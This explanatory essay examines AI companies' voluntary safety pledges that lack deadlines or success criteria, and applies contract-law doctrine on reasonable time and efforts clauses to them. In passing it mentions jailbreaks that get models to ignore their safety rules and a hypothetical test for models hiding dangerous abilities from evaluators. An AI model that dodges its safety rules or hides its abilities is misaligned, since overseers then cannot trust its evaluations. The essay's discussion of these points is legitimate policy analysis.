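# Open-ended AI safety pledges without deadlines or success criteria

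## What an open-ended safety pledge is

An open-ended AI safety pledge is a public promise, usually by an AI developer, that lacks a deadline, a success criterion, or both. A success criterion is a stated test that outsiders can use to check whether the developer has kept its promise. Since 2023, the leading developers have made many such pledges, including promises to invest in safety research, build tools that identify AI-made content, and define stricter safety levels before their models need them. Most are voluntary, and some of the best known exist because a government asked a group of companies to sign the same text.

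Suppose a company promises in July 2023 to advance safety research, and a year later it has nothing to show. Because the promise has no deadline, there is no day on which it becomes false. The company can say that the work is under way or will start next year, and it can give the same answer in 2030. Because the promise also has no success criterion, a company that published one modest paper in August 2023 could say that it had advanced safety research and was finished. Most people who heard the promise would reject both answers. Explaining what is wrong with them is harder, because that requires working out what the company owed in the first place.

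### The parts of a pledge

In a complete promise, a builder might agree to add a 20-square-metre room to a house by 1 June, to a standard the local building inspector will approve, and to send the owner a progress report every Friday. The agreement specifies who will act, what they will do, how much, by when, how the result will be judged, and what they will report along the way. Without the date, the owner cannot tell whether a slow builder is late. Without the inspector, the two can argue for years over whether a room without heating counts as a room. Without the Friday reports, the owner has to check progress in person.

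AI safety pledges nearly always specify who is making the promise and roughly what they will do. Other parts, such as a deadline or success criteria, are often missing, and the 2023 White House commitments lack several of them.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden's administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple brought the total to sixteen in July 2024. The document is three pages long and contains eight commitments. The signatories promised to

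- attack their own models in search of dangerous faults, a practice called red-teaming
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways of marking AI-made audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- give priority to research on societal risks
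- use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The full text appears in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. Its loosest sentence is under the seventh commitment, where companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with misuse of a product), advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. The sentence gives no amount or date, and the word "generally" loosens it further. The red-teaming commitment includes a somewhat firmer version, which names two fields of research, interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its decisions) and robustness against misuse, but it also gives no budget, number of staff or year.

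Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that none of the eight commitments defines satisfactory conduct, so they had to write their own criteria before they could score the signatories. They ask, for example, how much red-teaming the White House wanted. Only the commitment to publish reports on models lets the public see what a company has done, and nobody set up a way to monitor the others. Some commitments called for outside oversight, but the text did not settle who would do the auditing, as the Associated Press pointed out on the day of the announcement in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023).

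It is not entirely clear which companies the pledge binds. All sixteen signed essentially the same words, including some that, as Wang and colleagues observe, largely do not develop models and so have few weights to protect. In the July version, commitments that mention particular models cover only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, these commitments cover most of the large models that followed, but if the frontier moves as the industry does, they bind only the company in the lead. The September version instead compared each new model with the signatory's own best one, which suggests that someone had noticed the problem. The promise to advance safety research mentions no particular model, so this limit does not apply to it.

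The text's only statement about time is that the companies intend the commitments to stay in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. This sets how long a company should keep trying, but no deadline for finishing any part of the work.

### Four kinds of open-ended pledge

Pledges differ in what they leave open, and so in the kind of argument they produce later.

An effort pledge is a promise to work at something, such as advancing AI safety research. Arguments about such a pledge are mostly about how much work the company did, since almost any company can show that it did some.

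A result pledge is a promise that a particular thing will exist or be true. For example, the White House signatories said they would develop tools to determine whether a piece of audio or visual content came from their own systems. Leaving aside how well such a tool works, it either exists or does not, so the argument is mostly about time, because a company without one can always say it has not built it yet.

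An event-triggered pledge has no calendar date and falls due when, or before, a specified event happens. For example, the signatories promised to publish a report for every significant new model release within scope. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for its fourth AI Safety Level, one of its numbered tiers of safeguards, before it trained a model at the third. These pledges can be quite strict, but the company often controls the event. It decides when to release a model and has a large say in whether the release was "significant". The trigger is especially awkward in the commitment on marking AI-made content, which covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking system. A company that is slow to develop the watermark therefore also delays its duty to use it.

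Some pledges give a number but no schedule. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling very capable AI, but it didn't say how much it would use each year. An outsider checking after one year therefore has no target to compare the usage with, and a company that has used very little can say it plans to use the rest later.

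Many sentences mix these kinds, but sorting them is still useful because it shows which missing part a critic would have to supply before making an accusation.

### A promise with a date

In May 2024, ten months after the first White House announcement, sixteen organisations made a different kind of pledge, one with a due date. At the AI summit in Seoul, they agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. That summit opened on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous AI capabilities to required safeguards.

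| Part of the pledge | Advance AI safety research (White House, 2023) | Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Each signatory | Each signatory |
| Act | "Advancing" research | Publishing a document |
| How much | Not stated | One framework |
| By when | Not stated | The summit in France, February 2025 |
| Test | Not stated | Partial: the text lists what the company's approach should cover |
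| Reporting | None for this promise | The publication itself, plus updates when the approach changes |

The deadline let outsiders check whether signatories had kept the commitment. Nine days after it passed, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, published grades for the sixteen original signatories. It found that ten had failed to fulfil every component of the commitment in public, and it gave six of those ten an F. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled after the deadline by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, covers twenty signatories, including some that joined later. Twelve had published a framework and six had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

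The deadline settled when to check on the companies, but left much room to argue about what they needed to have by then. METR listed ten of the original sixteen signatories as having published something, while the Midas Project found that ten of the same sixteen had fallen short. Meta and xAI were in both groups, because METR counted whether a framework existed and the Midas Project checked whether it contained everything the company had promised. Meeting a deadline also does not prove that the promise changed anything. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), issued just before the summit, begins its account of the company's work on severe risks with a publication from December 2023, five months before Seoul.

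Only part of the Seoul text has a deadline, and the rest is much like the White House document. The signatories will "continually invest" in their ability to assess and reduce risks, and will assign "sufficient resources" to keeping their commitments. Both are effort pledges with no specified amount. The signatories also affirm a list of best practices that repeats most of the White House commitments, including prioritizing research on societal risks. They promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. This event-triggered pledge is potentially the most demanding line in the document, but each company sets its own thresholds. A signatory could therefore meet the deadline by publishing its framework on time, while all its other promises remained open-ended.

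### Why companies and governments choose open wording

Uncertainty is the most defensible reason for leaving a safety pledge open-ended. The White House text describes the testing of models for safety and capability as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the Seoul signatories cite "the evolving state of the science" when they reserve the right to change their approach. No company can honestly promise to explain the inner workings of large models by a set date. But a company that cannot predict what its research will find can still say how much it will spend and when it will report. Despite this uncertainty, the Seoul signatories accepted a deadline for a document they knew they could write.

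Open wording also makes agreement easier. In July 2023, seven competitors had to accept one text despite holding opposite views on some questions. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, give the example of releasing model weights for anyone to download, which Meta had done with some of its most advanced models and most of the others had avoided. The announcement says just that companies should release weights "only when intended", wording that all seven could accept. New York Times reporters, in an article the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, described the result as largely "the lowest common denominator" and open to a different interpretation by each company.

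Open-ended pledges also leave room to adapt, which governments wanted as well. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration presented the commitments as a "bridge to government action" while it prepared an executive order and Congress worked on bills. Officials can obtain voluntary promises quickly and see how a rough version of a rule works before writing it into law. Wang and colleagues accept that flexibility has value, but they argue that a text can let companies choose their methods and still be exact about the goal and the evidence that would show completion, if necessary in an appendix. That seems right, at least for the simpler commitments, though it is less obvious what such an appendix would contain for "advancing AI safety research".

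The last reason is that an open-ended pledge carries little risk of visible failure. The evidence for this is mostly about incentives, since companies do not advertise it. The New York Times reporters saw the July 2023 commitments as a way to forestall or shape regulation and to signal that the companies were handling the technology with care. An open-ended pledge serves both purposes on the day it is signed and sets no later date on which the company can visibly fail. Because the commitments had no due date, *MIT Technology Review* used the first anniversary to ask the original seven companies what they had done. According to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, the magazine found some welcome progress but could not tell whether the companies would have taken the same steps without the commitments.

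### Breach, shortfall and abandonment

Critics of AI companies tend to use "broken promise" for several different things. A company breaches a pledge when it fails to do, on time, what the pledge, fairly read, required. Mistral AI signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework when METR made its list after the deadline. This breached the part of the commitments that had a deadline, although they were voluntary and no regulator enforced them.

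A shortfall means doing less than a pledge led people to expect, whether or not that breaches the pledge. The White House signatories promised rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses in AI systems. A year later, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the reward programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told the publication that the commitment was worded so vaguely that even a programme with many exclusions "arguably complies". If so, these companies fell short without breaching the pledge. Stein-Perlman was more critical of OpenAI. Its programme looks much closer to a breach because it excluded problems with its models altogether, although the commitment explicitly mentions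 unsafe behaviours.

Abandonment is giving up a pledge, by statement or by conduct, before fulfilling it. It matters a great deal for a pledge without a deadline, because it can still happen on a particular day. A company that announces the end of all its work on watermarking abandons its watermarking pledge that day, however much time it might otherwise have had left. Abandonment is harder to identify when a company announces nothing but the staff leave and the budget goes elsewhere. Outsiders then have to judge from the company's conduct whether it is slow or has stopped trying, which requires some idea of how long it was entitled to take.

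## When a promise without a date falls due in contract law

When a contractual promise names no date, judges have long required performance within a reasonable time. Most AI safety pledges are not contracts, so no court will set that limit for them. Still, much of the method judges use to decide what is reasonable also works outside a courtroom.

### The rule

The classic English statement comes from *Hick v Raymond and Reid*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1893. A ship's cargo documents gave no date for unloading, and a dockworkers' strike stopped the work. The shipowner argued that the receivers of the cargo were responsible for any delay beyond the time unloading would ordinarily take. The receivers replied that the court should consider the actual circumstances, including the strike, provided the receivers had not caused them. The receivers won, according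 to isurv's *Hick v Raymond & Reid*. Lord Herschell observed that there is "no such thing as a reasonable time in the abstract". Lord Watson added that the rule applies to contracts generally, and that a party can meet its duty despite a long delay if the causes were beyond its control and it was neither negligent nor unreasonable.

In the United States, section 2-309 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, sets the same rule for sales of goods. The New York State Senate's *Absence of Specific Time Provisions; Notice of Termination* covers delivery "or any other action under a contract". If the parties have not agreed on a time and the Code does not supply one, the time "shall be a reasonable time".

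The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law by a private body, the American Law Institute, has a broader version in section 204. If two parties have made a bargain definite enough to be a contract but left out an essential term, the court supplies a term that is reasonable in the circumstances. Speidel (1982), in *Restatement Second*, presents the section as part of a long move away from strict rules. Earlier in the century, Samuel Williston, the leading American scholar of contracts, held that a promise of services at a price "to be agreed" created no obligation, because either side could refuse to agree. Later lawyers preferred to ask whether the parties meant to conclude a bargain and, if they did, to fill the gap.

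Two parties can agree that one of them will choose the date, but a court will not infer this just because the contract gives no date. This would matter if a company argued that it had left out the date on purpose, to keep the choice for itself. Conventus Law (2018) describes a similar argument in a 2017 Scottish case. A bank had agreed to arrange the sale of a developer's 26 properties and use the proceeds to pay off his loan. The agreement gave no date, and years later the properties were still unsold. The court found nothing in the wording or the background to show that the parties had left the timing entirely to the bank, so the bank had to sell within a reasonable time.

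### How a court finds the reasonable time

The reasonable time for performance normally starts when the parties make the contract, according to *Time of performance* (2016), part of Trans-Lex's collection of international commercial principles. Its length depends first on the task. *Open Terms Relating to Time in Contracts for the Sale of Goods* (Howard, 1973) collects examples. One Canadian court accepted ten days for a car in a particular colour, which the dealer had to order from the manufacturer. Another accepted four months for building a piano that differed from the seller's usual orders. The reasonable time is short if the goods are ready on the day of the contract, or if they lose value while the buyer waits, as fruit, vegetables and the latest fashions do.

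The court then looks at what the parties expected. An estimate from the person doing the work is evidence of how long it should take, but not a deadline. The other side's needs also count if the promisor knew about them. A seller who knows that the buyer must finish a job for someone else by a certain day has to deliver early enough to make that possible.

Judges have not always agreed on which causes excuse a delay. In 1868 Mr Justice Blackburn said that a promisor whose performance depends on no one else must pay for a delay, even one with an unforeseen cause outside its control. Howard disagrees and sides with the approach in *Hick*, under which outside events extend the time. On either view, a promisor gets no extra time for a delay it causes itself.

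Finally, the court considers how both sides behaved. The customer may have held up the work by withholding information or said nothing for months, or the supplier may have stopped trying. According to the official comments on section 2-309, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the Code, when both parties let a reasonable time pass in silence, their conduct may extend that time.

A judge weighs all this afterwards, so neither party can calculate the exact date in advance. The American scholar Arthur Corbin, whom Howard quotes, admitted that the standard is indefinite but thought it "practically workable".

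### Astea v Time

The dispute between Astea and Time Group shows the method at work on a software project, which is closer to AI safety work than a cargo is. Time made and sold personal computers. It was replacing the computer system behind its call centre with three packages: an accounting package called Tetra CS/3, a sales package called Pulse that Time produced itself, and Astea's ServiceAlliance, which would manage service and repairs. Astea had to configure its software and connect it to the other two. The law firm account in Pinsent Masons' *Astea (UK) Limited v Timegroup Limited* gives the history:

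| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | The companies sign. The contract gives 1 August as the date for going live, although they have already agreed on 1 September |
| Autumn 2000 | The date slips to 30 October and then to 6 November |
| Mid-November 2000 | Astea installs the software that connects the three packages. Time takes over testing, with Astea's staff helping, and is slow to pay |
| 6 March 2001 | The managing directors meet. Time suggests suspending the work while it decides whether to go on |
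| After the meeting | Time refuses to pay the outstanding invoices, and Astea sues |

Time's main defence was that Astea's delay amounted to repudiation, a breach serious enough to let Time end the contract. By the trial, both companies accepted that Astea had to finish within a reasonable time, so Judge Richard Seymour had to decide whether that time had run out by 6 March 2001.

In *Astea (UK) Ltd v Time Group Ltd*, decided on 9 April 2003, he gave an incomplete list of what a court would probably consider: any estimate the supplier gave, whether and why the supplier exceeded it, whether the customer or third parties had to take part, and what caused the delay. Time Group had to prove its case but called no expert to say how long such a project should take. Instead, it argued that Astea had assigned too few staff to meet its own original estimate.

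The judge held that a reasonable time had not yet run out. Time had been slow to choose hardware and supply data, and it had fallen out with the supplier of Tetra CS/3. Some of Astea's staff had been ill, but Time could not have received the connecting software before 30 October anyway, because its other two packages were not ready. Astea's staff had been willing and helpful during testing. Even if a reasonable time had run out, the judge would not have let Time end the contract, because Astea had never refused to finish. He also found that Time had not shown any loss.

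So a project can be seven months past its first planned date without being late in law. But the result depended heavily on Time's own part in the delay, and a supplier that had caused the same delay alone would have had a much weaker case.

### When lateness ends a contract

When "time is of the essence" in a contract, any delay, however slight, lets the other side end the contract. Otherwise, being late does not by itself give the other side that right. *So What If Time Is of the Essence?* (Stannard, 2005) traces the old, mistaken idea that missing a date is a breach only when time is of the essence. The House of Lords rejected that idea in 1980. Lord Edmund-Davies said that courts had never held "that a man who had broken his word had kept it". The late party owes damages whether or not time is of the essence.

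*Peregrine Systems Ltd v Steria Ltd* (2004), which Judge Seymour also heard, applies the distinction to a contract without delivery dates. In March 2002 Peregrine agreed, for £800,000, to license call-centre software to Steria and help install it. Steria paid £100,000, then ended the agreement in February 2003, and Peregrine sued for the rest.

Peregrine won, both initially and on appeal in 2005. According to SCL's *Do Your Contracts Need Rebooting?* (2005), the contract obliged Peregrine to supply £200,000 worth of installation work, whether or not that finished the job, but Steria believed that this part of the price bought a complete installation. The Court of Appeal added that a duty to perform within a reasonable time does not make time of the essence. Even if Peregrine had been late, Steria would have had to show that the delay deprived it of substantially the whole benefit of the contract.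 Steria had also weakened its position by never clearly telling Peregrine that its managers had privately decided on "fix it or forget it". Meanwhile, it used the software, accepted new deliveries and had an employee trained on it.

Whether a delay entitles the other party to end a contract depends on what the promise was for. In *Telford Homes (Creekside) Limited v Ampurius Nu Homes Holdings Limited*, Lord Justice Lewison (2013) considered a developer that had agreed to build four blocks and grant an investor 999-year leases of the commercial space. The developer ran short of money, stopped work on two blocks in June 2009 and restarted on 4 October 2010. The investor, unaware that work had restarted, ended the contract on 22 October. The Court of Appeal held that the developer had breached its duties but that the investor had no right to end the contract. Losing about a year out of 999 did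 not take away a substantial part of the benefit, and work had already resumed, with "boots and shovels on the ground", when the investor ended the contract.

Delay still has a limit. Lewison quotes an earlier judge, Devlin, who said that a party "may not purchase indefinite delay by paying damages". But a court will find it hard to rule that a delay justifies ending the contract while the late party is visibly trying to perform. If a party gives up on performing, by words or by conduct, that is a separate ground for ending the contract.

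### Notices that set a date

A customer can remove much of this uncertainty by sending a notice that sets a deadline. In *Charles Rickards Ltd v Oppenheim* (1950), a man had ordered a body for his Rolls-Royce chassis. The builders missed the agreed date, and he kept waiting and pressing them to finish. He then told them he would cancel unless they delivered within four weeks. They did not, and when they later offered him the finished car, he refused it. The court ruled in his favour. He had given up the original date by continuing to wait, but he could set a new one as long as the notice was reasonable when he gave it.

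That contract began with a date. If a contract never had one, the customer has to wait longer before sending a notice. Under *Behzadi v Shaftsbury Hotels*, a party can fix a final date only after an unreasonable delay, because until then nobody has broken the contract. A long notice period can help show that the new date is fair. In a Singapore software dispute that Legal Wires describes, the customer set a final date three months ahead, and the court found this reasonable because the project was already badly behind.

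Under the American comments on section 2-309, good faith normally requires a party to give notice before treating a contract as broken because a reasonable time has expired. If one party proposes a time limit and the other does not reply, the other is taken to have agreed. If the other objects, the first can demand assurance of performance. Section 2-609 of the Code lets a party with reasonable grounds for doubt make this demand in writing. If the other party does not give adequate assurance within a reasonable time, which cannot exceed 30 days, it has repudiated the contract, so a duty that had no date can acquire one within weeks.

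Time never sent Astea such a notice. Pinsent Masons thinks one would have strengthened Time's defence, and advises customers to state the date in the notice and explain why it is necessary and reasonable.

### Why most AI safety pledges are not contracts

All these rules assume that a contract exists. As Speidel explains, American law generally requires both sides to agree to a bargain, with consideration, which means something given or promised in return. According to CALI's introduction for law students, *Which Promises are Enforced?*, there must also be some evidence that the promisor meant to be legally bound. A related set of materials, Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts*, uses the example of a professor who promises on the first day that the class will enjoy the course, a promise that nobody thinks would let a bored student sue.

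The White House commitments fall short on each point. The companies called them voluntary, and although they may have hoped for lighter regulation in return, that hope does not amount to a bargain. They also made the promise to no one in particular. In *Astea* the software was promised to a specific customer for its call centre, whereas a promise to advance safety research is addressed to everyone, so no individual can show that the company owes the research to them.

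Ordinary contract rules would, however, apply if a developer wrote a safety promise into a contract with a customer or a government agency. American courts also sometimes enforce a promise made without a bargain when someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. A member of the public would struggle to show that kind of reliance on a general pledge about research.

### Whether a letter could set the date

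Suppose a group of senators writes to an AI company about a pledge the company made two years ago and asks it to finish by June. The letter resembles the Rolls-Royce owner's notice, which let him refuse the car and keep his money, but it lacks that legal force because the senators have no contract to end. The company's silence doesn't amount to agreement either, because the company never entered a relationship in which it owed the senators an answer.

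The letter could still be useful. It would show that the company knew people were waiting, so it could not later claim that nobody had minded. If the company replied with its own date, the pledge would have a deadline that the company had chosen. If it replied that June was impossible and explained why, outsiders would learn something about the cause of the delay. If it did not reply, that would be weak evidence that the work had stalled, though some companies ignore most of their mail.

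To serve this purpose, a letter has to do more than request information, which is all *MIT Technology Review*'s anniversary enquiry to the White House signatories did. Even between parties to a contract, such a request is less than a proposed time limit. A better letter would quote the pledge, say why a reasonable time has passed, propose a date with reasons, and ask the company to accept it or offer another. A journalist can write this as well as a senator can, but the government that asked for the pledge is better placed than either because it is the closest to being the party the company made its promise to.

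### An invented pledge at one, two and four years

A hypothetical developer called Larch promises to publish its method for testing whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities from its evaluators, but gives no date. Its head of safety tells an interviewer that the job should take about nine months. Before publication, an outside laboratory must confirm that releasing the method would not help anyone misuse the models.

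After one year, Larch has published only an outline. It has overrun its estimate by three months, mostly because the laboratory was short of staff and started late. Larch has four people on the project and is plainly still working on it, so it is not late under the *Astea* factors.

The laboratory approves publication in month 15. Larch then moves three of the four people to a product launch. By the end of the second year, two competitors have published similar methods, each after about a year's work. Larch is now probably late, because the main cause of the delay is its own choice about staff. It might answer that it had to revise the method because of newer models. That would be a fair defence if true, and a critic would need evidence against it.

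After four years Larch still has not published the method, although it quotes results from it in reports on its own models. The method therefore exists, Larch trusts it, and it needs perhaps a few weeks of editing. This is a breach on any sensible reading. The delay has also destroyed most of the pledge's value, because the models that outsiders wanted to check have gone out of use. A test for this year's models loses its value quickly, like the fruit and vegetables, whereas a year's delay does little harm to a 999-year lease.

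Whether a reasonable time has passed depends on more than the number of years. If Larch had instead discovered in the second year that models could defeat the method, said so publicly and kept working on a replacement, it might still be within a reasonable time at four years, even though it had published no more than in the first example.

### Where the analogy fails

Under the test, a result pledge such as Larch's can be overdue even if the company never gave a date. Critics who use the test also have to accept the parts that are less convenient for them, including the burden of proof and the allowance for honest delay.

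That burden is much heavier outside court. Judge Seymour could hear from both companies about who was ill, who paid late and which package was not ready. An outsider usually cannot see how many people an AI company has assigned to a pledge, or why it moved them. If critics must prove why a pledge was delayed and only the company knows, a secretive company will nearly always escape blame. It seems fairer to expect the company to explain a delay once it looks long, although contract law does not shift the burden in this way.

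Steria could have complained to Peregrine at any time, so it was fair to hold Steria's conduct against it. The public's silence, by contrast, should not give a company more time to keep a safety pledge. No one can complain or grant an extension on behalf of the whole public, and many of the people the pledge is meant to protect have never heard of it.

The reasonable-time test works worst for pledges of effort. A court can ask how long it takes to build a piano because it knows what a finished piano is, but "advancing AI safety research" has no finished state. Under a separate rule in Section 2-309, contracts that call for repeated performance over an indefinite period last for a reasonable time, and either side may end them, normally after reasonable notice. Applied to an effort pledge with no stated duration, this rule would let a company stop the work but would normally require it to give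 notice first. It would not settle how much work the company owed in the meantime.

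## How much effort a promise to try requires

Businesses often promise each other that they will try to do something, much as AI developers promise to invest in safety research, and judges have had to decide how much effort such promises require.

### Why contracts promise effort

A party to a contract is normally liable if it fails to deliver what it promised, however hard it tried. *Is This Really the Best We Can Do?* (Thau 2021), a study of American cases, gives the example of a Minnesota builder who agreed to construct a building on land that turned out to be quicksand. In 1874 the state's supreme court held him in breach anyway, remarking that he could have promised less.

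A party that does not fully control a goal can promise less by using an efforts clause, which commits it to "best efforts", "reasonable efforts" or "commercially reasonable efforts" towards that goal. Adams (2019), a specialist in contract drafting, gives the examples of obtaining a government permit, getting consumers to buy a product, and goals that depend on the weather or other unpredictable natural conditions. Safety research is similar, because a company can decide how many people work on a problem but cannot guarantee that they will solve it.

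A promise of "reasonable" efforts protects both sides. Suppose a contract says only that Jones will promote Smith's widgets. Thau points out that Jones could claim to have done so after spending one minute and a few dollars, while Smith could claim that Jones must go bankrupt trying. The word "reasonable" rules out both readings. Parties often leave it undefined on purpose, because negotiating every step takes time and money, and a court can fill in the details if they disagree. A company that makes a vague public pledge also avoids working out the details, but there is usually no court to supply them later.

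### Bloor v Falstaff

*Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (Friendly, 1979), one of the most discussed American cases on how much effort a contract requires, concerned a cheap beer called Ballantine. Its brewery, an old one in Newark, New Jersey, had lost money since 1965. A property conglomerate with no brewing experience bought it in 1969, raised advertising to $1 million a year and increased sales, but still lost $15.5 million in 33 months. On 31 March 1972 Falstaff bought the Ballantine brands for $4 million, plus 50 cents for every barrel it sold over the next six years. Because part of the price depended on sales, the contract required Falstaff to "use its best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales".

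For three years Falstaff kept up Ballantine's advertising and claimed to have lost $22 million on the brand. By early 1975 it was struggling to pay wages. Paul Kalmanovitz, a businessman with 40 years in the industry, put in money, took control and started cutting costs. He summed up his approach as "We sell beer and you pay for it". He cut Ballantine's advertising from $1 million to $115,000 a year. He also closed four of Falstaff's six distribution centres, including the one that supplied small shops and bars around New York. The distributor Falstaff then chose for that area owned a competing brand. Guinness-Harp offered to distribute Ballantine in New York City, but Falstaff did not accept. Falstaff also stopped setting sales goals for its salesmen.

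Falstaff recovered and earned $8.7 million in 1976. Ballantine's sales were 30% below their 1974 level in 1975 and 46% below it in 1976. Over the same period, brewers outside the fifteen largest gained 2% and then lost 13%. James Bloor, the trustee of the old Ballantine company, sued for the lost royalties and won, and Falstaff lost its appeal.

Judge Friendly accepted that Falstaff could give reasonable consideration to its own interests. Neither he nor the trial judge thought that it had to bankrupt itself for Ballantine, or even sell the beer at a substantial loss. Falstaff could sacrifice as much volume as it liked for profit with its own brands, but it had promised volume for Ballantine, so it could not pursue profit there without fairly considering the effect on sales. Once the danger of insolvency had passed, Falstaff had to at least explore whether it could slow the decline in Ballantine's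 sales without losing much money.

Friendly also made the case easier for Bloor to prove. Bloor only had to show that Falstaff "simply didn't care" about Ballantine's volume, not list the steps that Falstaff should have taken. Falstaff then had to prove that it could not have done anything significant without financial disaster.

Bloor lost another claim, that Falstaff had substantially discontinued distribution of Ballantine. The contract set a payment of $1.1 million for each remaining year if that happened. Bloor cited a 63% fall in sales between 1974 and 1977, but the judges disagreed, partly because Falstaff still sold 518,899 barrels in 1977. A company can therefore breach a promise of effort long before it stops doing the work.

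### "Best" efforts and "reasonable" efforts

Many lawyers believe that the adjective before "efforts" matters a lot in a contract, and they spend billable hours arguing over which one to use. A committee of the American Bar Association ranks five versions of the phrase, from "best efforts", which it takes to mean doing essentially everything in one's power, down to "good faith efforts", which requires honesty and fair dealing. The New York City Bar Association (2023) describes lawyers' beliefs about these phrases as "lore".

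Thau found that most American courts that have considered the question treat "best", "reasonable" and "commercially reasonable" efforts as the same thing. These include courts in New York and Delaware, the most important states for American corporate law. One federal appeals court wrote that best efforts "cannot mean everything possible under the sun". Courts disagree more about how much effort this single standard requires. Some equate best efforts with the good faith that every contract already requires, which makes the clause redundant. Others require diligence, and many require all reasonable efforts. Thau thinks courts should treat the terms as higher and lower standards, because people who write "best" presumably mean more than people who write "reasonable".

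Canadian courts do rank the phrases. In *Atmospheric Diving Systems v International Hard Suits* (1994), the Supreme Court of British Columbia held that "best efforts" is a higher duty than "reasonable effort" and requires taking all reasonable steps in good faith and "leaving no stone unturned". Ratnayake (2022), in *Interpreting Efforts Clauses in a Commercial Contract*, quotes the court's seven principles. Under one of them, a party that did not try is liable even if it would have failed anyway. Inevitable failure affects only the damages, and that party has to prove it. An Ontario court had held in 1990 that the promisor must put the other side's interests first but need not sacrifice itself totally. Judge Friendly's standard was less strict, requiring only fair consideration of the other side's interests.

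The Canadian standard still has limits, because judges read the phrase in light of the contract and its purpose. In 1911 an English court also spoke of leaving no stone unturned when it considered a railway company's promise to develop traffic on another company's line, and CMS's *Best endeavours and reasonable endeavours in commercial contracts* notes that the railway did not have to "overstep the limits of reason". Since the Canadian definition refers to "reasonable steps", the Canadian and English standards may be closer than they sound. Adams is harsher, and a column on his site calls the Canadian analysis "poppycock" (Adams Drafting, 2014).

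AI developers seldom promise their best efforts. They "commit generally" to advancing safety research, or say they will "continually invest" in managing risks. If American courts treated those words as they treat efforts clauses, a company would still owe a reasonable effort, so the weaker wording would make little difference. Under the Canadian approach, the company would owe less than one that had promised its best efforts. But no version of the rule allows a company to do nothing. Even an American court that equated best efforts with good faith required "active exploitation" of the product.

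### Whether the promise needs a yardstick

In New York, a company might have the more basic defence that its promise is too vague to enforce. In *Mocca Lounge* (1983), a state appeals court held that even an express best-efforts clause needs "a clear set of guidelines" for measuring the effort. The contract had none, and the judges refused to supply them because that would have meant writing a new contract for the parties.

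Other New York judges enforce such clauses anyway. Hall and Archer (2023), in *Commercial division update*, say that the state's specialist business courts look outside the contract for a standard of effort, such as industry custom or the parties' past conduct. In one case, a condominium's developer had promised its best efforts to obtain a tax benefit for the building. The contract required it to file all applications and follow the procedures on time, and an official guidebook explained the procedures. The developer filed an incomplete application and ignored several notices about it, so the court found that it had not used its best efforts. According to the Commercial Division Blog (2014), the court also observed that New York's highest court had not endorsed the requirement for clear guidelines. Hall and Archer warn, though, that a victory in the business courts may not survive an appeal.

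If people judged public pledges by the *Mocca Lounge* rule, a company could never breach its promise to advance AI safety research, because the promise has no guidelines. Vaguer pledges would protect companies more. That may be tolerable between two businesses that could both have asked for clearer wording, but the public had no chance to ask.

The business courts' approach seems fairer, but because there is no official guide for safety research, critics would have to judge a company's effort by what it did before, what its competitors do and what it has said about the pledge. The White House red-teaming commitment helps a little because it names interpretability and robustness against misuse. A signatory with nobody working on either would find it hard to argue that the text was too vague to apply.

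### The evidence courts use

The simplest evidence of effort is spending before and after the promise. Falstaff's advertising cut was striking because both Falstaff and the previous owner had spent nearly nine times as much before it. The promisor should explain such a cut, though the cut alone does not prove a breach, since the old budget may have been wasteful.

Judges also compare the promisor with similar companies. To estimate how many sales Ballantine had lost, the trial judge assumed that the beer's sales should have fallen only as fast as those of Rheingold and Schaefer, two other cheap beers from the north-east. The comparison can also help the promisor. A Delaware court found that Cephalon, a drug company, had not breached its promise to make commercially reasonable efforts to develop a drug for a particular disease. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Opines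 on Meaning of Commercially Reasonable Efforts* (2024), the court noted that competitors had dropped similar programmes after failed trials, though it did not treat this as decisive.

Sometimes the contract specifies how to judge a company's effort. The law firm Quinn Emanuel distinguishes "outward-facing" clauses, which compare the company with others in its industry, from "inward-facing" ones, which compare it with its own normal practice.

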